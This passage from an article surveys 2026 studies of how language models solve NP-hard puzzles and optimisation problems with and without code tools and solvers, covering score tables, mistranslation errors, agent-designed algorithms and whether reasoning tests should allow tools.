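Pati and colleagues gave twelve models the 329 instances of their harder set in both conditions. The instances cover 39 types of problem, such as placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another, or building a network that avoids a given pattern. A solver certified whether each instance has a solution, and the checker accepts any valid one. (Every instance had defeated at least one leading model without tools.)

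In the tools condition, the models could run Python with three standard packages for solving logical constraints. They had eight rounds of tool calls, and each call could run for up to 60 seconds. The sandbox blocked access to the internet and the benchmark's checking code.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The last column counts only the answers that a model reached within four rounds.

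| Model | No tools | Tools, eight rounds | Tools, first four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 66.9 | 80.9 | 63.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.6 | 77.5 | 59.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.7 | 72.9 | 50.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.5 | 70.5 | 33.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 58.1 | 66.6 | 45.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 39.5 | 41.3 | 23.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 39.5 | 36.5 | 31.0 |

Tools raised the average score of the six leading models from 43.8% to 71.8%, and that of all twelve by about 20 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from eleventh place to fourth. It ran without its reasoning mode, while GPT-5.5 ran at high reasoning effort, so Sonnet's text-only score of 18.5% is a poor guide to how well it could search in text with reasoning on. Pati and colleagues conclude that tools can partly substitute for reasoning.

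Tools also helped the models in different ways. Sonnet submitted 175 invalid solutions without tools and 70 with them. GPT-5.5 submitted 40 without tools and 44 with them, and improved mainly because it ran out of tokens on 10 instances with tools instead of 55 without.

With tools, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each submitted 44 invalid solutions. A model that can run code can test its answer before submitting it, so an invalid answer often means the model tested it against the wrong rules. The model may have misread the question, or the question may be unclear.

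Some questions in the easier set may be flawed. Their prompts fix part of the solution in advance, which ought to reduce the search. Yet with tools, five of the six leading models scored 81% to 84% on these questions, compared with 98% to 100% on the other solvable ones. The two groups may contain different types of problem, but such similar scores from five models suggest a shared obstacle, perhaps in how the prompts present the fixed values.

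### Saying that a solution exists and producing one

Without tools, Sonnet correctly judged whether a solution existed for 72.0% of the instances, but only 18.5% of its answers passed the full check, which also requires a valid solution wherever one exists. Pati and colleagues call this difference the witness gap and take it as evidence that deciding whether a solution exists is easier than constructing one.

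A model can know that a problem is solvable without solving it. Mathematicians have proved that n queens fit on an n-by-n board for every n from 4 upwards, so a model can recall the theorem and answer "yes" without finding a placement. But Sonnet's scores have a simpler explanation, which is that it called almost everything solvable. It gave the right verdict on about 220 of the 228 solvable instances but only 17 of the 101 unsolvable ones. Calling every instance solvable would score 69.3% on verdicts, so most of Sonnet's gap comes from this habit.

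In principle, a model that can reliably decide whether a solution exists can use that ability to find one. As with the knapsack items earlier, it could place one queen, check whether the rest still fit, and repeat. The theorem about queens doesn't help with these checks, because it covers only empty boards, and completing a partly filled board is NP-complete. A wide gap between deciding and solving therefore suggests that the model's verdicts don't come from a general decision method.

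Tools narrowed Sonnet's gap from 53.5 points to 21.3. GPT-5.5's hardly changed, at 12.2 points without tools and 13.3 with them.

### What a tool budget measures

Pati and colleagues calculated the four-round column in the table from the logs of the eight-round runs, rather than rerunning the models with a smaller limit. They counted an answer only if the model had reached it within four rounds. With four rounds instead of eight, Sonnet lost 37 points, the largest loss, and GPT-5.5 lost about 18.

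More than half of Sonnet's correct answers took more than four rounds. If Sonnet had known about a real four-round limit, it might have skipped exploratory steps and scored higher than in the replay. Pati and colleagues therefore treat the replayed scores as lower bounds. The models did not know about the eight-round limit either, and it was too low for some of them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed 57 instances by reaching it, so its score might rise with a larger limit.

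In the logs, about 60% of Sonnet's code calls and 47% of GPT-5.5's were loops that tried possibilities one after another without a solver. Grok 4.20 used the solver Z3 in 44% of its calls.

Tools made GPT-5.5 more accurate. They also cut its average cost per instance from 28 cents to 15 and its average time from 175 seconds to 91. Sonnet's cost rose from 7 cents to 17 because it went back and forth with the sandbox more often.

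### Where the translation goes wrong

When a solver does the searching, most of the remaining mistakes are in translating the problem for it. *OPT-Engine* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared three conditions on ten families of optimisation problem at increasing sizes: text only, Python without a solver, and a program that calls the solver Gurobi. Text-only accuracy collapsed as instances grew, while accuracy with the solver stayed high or fell slightly. Python alone reduced arithmetic mistakes but did not prevent the collapse.

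On small travelling salesman instances, the text-only models listed the possible tours. Beyond a certain size they switched to quick rules such as visiting the nearest city next, and their answers stopped getting longer. Peran and colleagues report such a switch between five and eight cities, although eight cities allow only 2,520 tours.

Chen and colleagues then looked for what makes translation hard. Accuracy changed little when they complicated the wording without changing the underlying problem, or when they added a constant to the objective. It fell markedly, with and without the solver, when they added a few simple constraints that barely changed the mathematics.

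The choice of programming language matters too. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, had three models write one program for each of 100 problems and ran the programs on 4,577 instances, with a limit of 256 seconds each. The programs used plain Python with no solver, Python that passes the constraints to the solver in OR-Tools, or MiniZinc, a language for stating such problems, with the same solver. The table gives the percentage of instances solved correctly.

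| Form of the program | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Python | 63.4 | 60.6 | 29.1 |
| Python with OR-Tools | 70.2 | 71.6 | 43.9 |
| MiniZinc with the same solver | 52.2 | 54.4 | 30.0 |

The last two rows share a solver, so the difference between them comes from the translation, probably because the models have seen far more Python than MiniZinc. The most common failure in every form was running out of time, which shows that search is still hard on large enough instances, even with a solver.

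Wang and colleagues also examined the Python programs whose answers satisfied the program's own constraints but broke the original rules. They checked the twelve problems with the most such errors, and every case was a mistranslation:

- In 38% of cases, the model had dropped one or two rules from a long description.
- In 36%, the program and the checker disagreed about the format of the answer.
- In 16%, the model had written down a familiar problem instead of the one in front of it. In the travelling purchaser problem, for example, a buyer visits only as many markets as the shopping list requires, and a model made the route pass through all of them.
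- In 10%, the model had misread a zero or a negative number in the data as "no connection".

The third kind is the failure Duchnowski and colleagues found when GPT-4o answered an inverted question by solving the textbook version. A model that calls a solver can still fail this way.

When Wang and colleagues also asked models for efficient programs, the median speed-up was between 3% and 12%, and DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy with OR-Tools fell from 43.9% to 36.5%. The request led models to add unjustified shortcuts, such as limits on the size of the answer that sometimes excluded the optimum.

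When a model mistranslates a problem into code, the mistake is hard to catch because the program usually runs without an error message. Peran and colleagues cite results on RetailOpt-190, a set of 190 retail planning problems. DeepSeek-V3.2's programs produced a feasible answer to their own version of the problem 91.1% of the time, but that version was correct only 0.5% of the time. For Claude Opus, the figures were 72.1% and 22.6%. Sending error messages back to the model helps only with coding errors, which make up 21% to 31% of failures.

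A better test is to change a number in one of the rules and see whether the optimum changes. If it doesn't, the rule may be missing from the program. Using this test raised Claude Opus's score from 22.6% to 31.1%. It can give false alarms, because some rules don't affect the optimum even when the program includes them. The RetailOpt problems suit the test well because all their rules affect the optimum.

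*Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (2026) reports that reasoning models asked only to write a solver's input may still try to solve the problem in their chain of thought. This extra reasoning is longer on hard instances, where the solver would save the most work.

### Grading the program instead of the answer

A benchmark can also ask for a program and score it on instances that the model has never seen. The instances can then be far larger, since they no longer have to fit in a prompt. *CO-Bench* (Sun, Feng and colleagues, 2026) does this for 36 problems and 6,482 instances, mostly from a long-established public library. *FrontierCO* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses eight problems with much larger instances. The most recent study, *How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026), tested coding agents, which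 are models that can edit files, run programs and revise their work without step-by-step direction.

| Study | Largest instances | Time per instance | Human-designed comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 11,000 variables | 10 seconds | Existing solvers, selected and tuned in about 30 minutes per problem | Best agent 0.842, solvers 0.797 |
| Feng and colleagues | 10 million cities | 1 hour | A leading solver for each problem | Best agent's average gap: 7% on the easy set, 19% on the hard set |
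| Lv and colleagues | 47,608 cities | Up to 1 hour | Specialised expert solvers | From scratch, agents won on one scheduling problem and lost badly on the travelling salesman problem |

The agents' lead in the first row is less impressive than it looks. Sun and colleagues score an answer by how close it comes to the best known value, and a timeout or a broken rule scores zero. The human-designed solvers gave valid answers to every test instance on only 61% of the problems, so the ten-second limit may have lowered their score considerably. The best agent managed this on 55.5%. The agents also had 64 attempts at each problem, with feedback on practice instances. The best model with a single attempt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 0.651. Keeping the best of many independent attempts by o3-mini raised its score to 0.774.

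With an hour per instance and stronger opponents, the agents usually lost. The exceptions were the hard set of a vehicle-routing problem and the easy set of a problem about choosing unconnected points in a network. On the travelling salesman problem, the agents fell far behind. Feng and colleagues suspect that the models have learned many methods but can't reliably tell which will work. The programs mostly combined standard techniques, such as simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse answer to escape a dead end. Feng and colleagues could trace every idea in the programs to an existing algorithm.

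Lv and colleagues used current agents and found a similar split. Agents that started from nothing beat the two human-written programs on a scheduling problem where every job passes through the same machines in the same order and the aim is to finish the last job as early as possible. They stayed well behind on the travelling salesman problem and two of the three industrial problems. The strongest agent, which runs GPT-6 Astra, did not take part in this test, so the result doesn't show what the best model can build from scratch. It took part only in a second test, where all the agents improved existing programs. In that test, the agents' changes to the leading travelling salesman program helped no more than changing a single setting, the number of candidate tours it keeps.

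*OPT-BENCH* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) grades programs only on its 20 machine-learning tasks. For its ten NP-hard problems, the model writes out the solution itself, without code, and a checker reports any broken rule or the value achieved. The model can then try again, up to 20 times. With its earlier attempts and feedback in view, GPT-4o did better on 18 of the 20 machine-learning tasks but on only four of the ten NP-hard problems. When a route had one faulty link, models often threw the whole route away instead of repairing it.

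DeepSeek-V3.1 in its reasoning mode did best on the NP-hard problems. With feedback, it covered 79% of the distance from the starting solution to a human-written heuristic's solution, compared with 76% without feedback. A checker that only identifies errors is evidently much less useful to a model than a solver.

### Should a test of reasoning allow tools?

One view is that a test without tools measures a skill nobody needs. A firm planning its deliveries would run a solver, which is faster and can prove its answer optimal. Peran and colleagues add that other people can inspect a written formulation, whereas a tour at the end of a long chain of thought comes with no such record. By this standard, GPT-5.5's 80.9% with tools is the relevant score, because its users would never impose the restriction behind its 66.9% without them.

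The opposite view is that tools hide the reasoning the test is meant to measure. A few lines of code can try all 16.8 million selections of a 24-item knapsack, and a model can write those lines from memory. Yang and colleagues left out problems in P to prevent such shortcuts, but brute force also works on their hardest bandwidth instances. People who hold this view use knapsack problems as a convenient example of a long task in which each step depends on earlier ones, and many such tasks have no solver.

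The first view is right about practical usefulness, and the second is right that small instances become trivial once code is allowed. But a model with tools still has to reason. Noticing that a purchaser may skip some markets, for example, takes careful reading and thought, and current models still get such things wrong.

Testing without tools can show how long a search a model can carry out in text before it makes a mistake or gives up. It can't show whether the model would solve a user's problem, as Sonnet's rise from 18.5% to 70.5% demonstrates. Testing with tools can show whether the model understands the problem well enough to state it. For that purpose, making instances larger mostly tests the solver, and the results of Chen and colleagues suggest adding unusual constraints instead. A separate test of whether a model can design a good algorithm needs large unseen instances, a generous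 time limit and strong human-designed algorithms for comparison.

Running both conditions on the same instances also helps explain individual failures. If a model fails an instance in text but solves it with tools, it probably interpreted the question correctly but failed in the search. If it fails both times, someone should reread the question, because the model may have misinterpreted it or the question may be badly stated.
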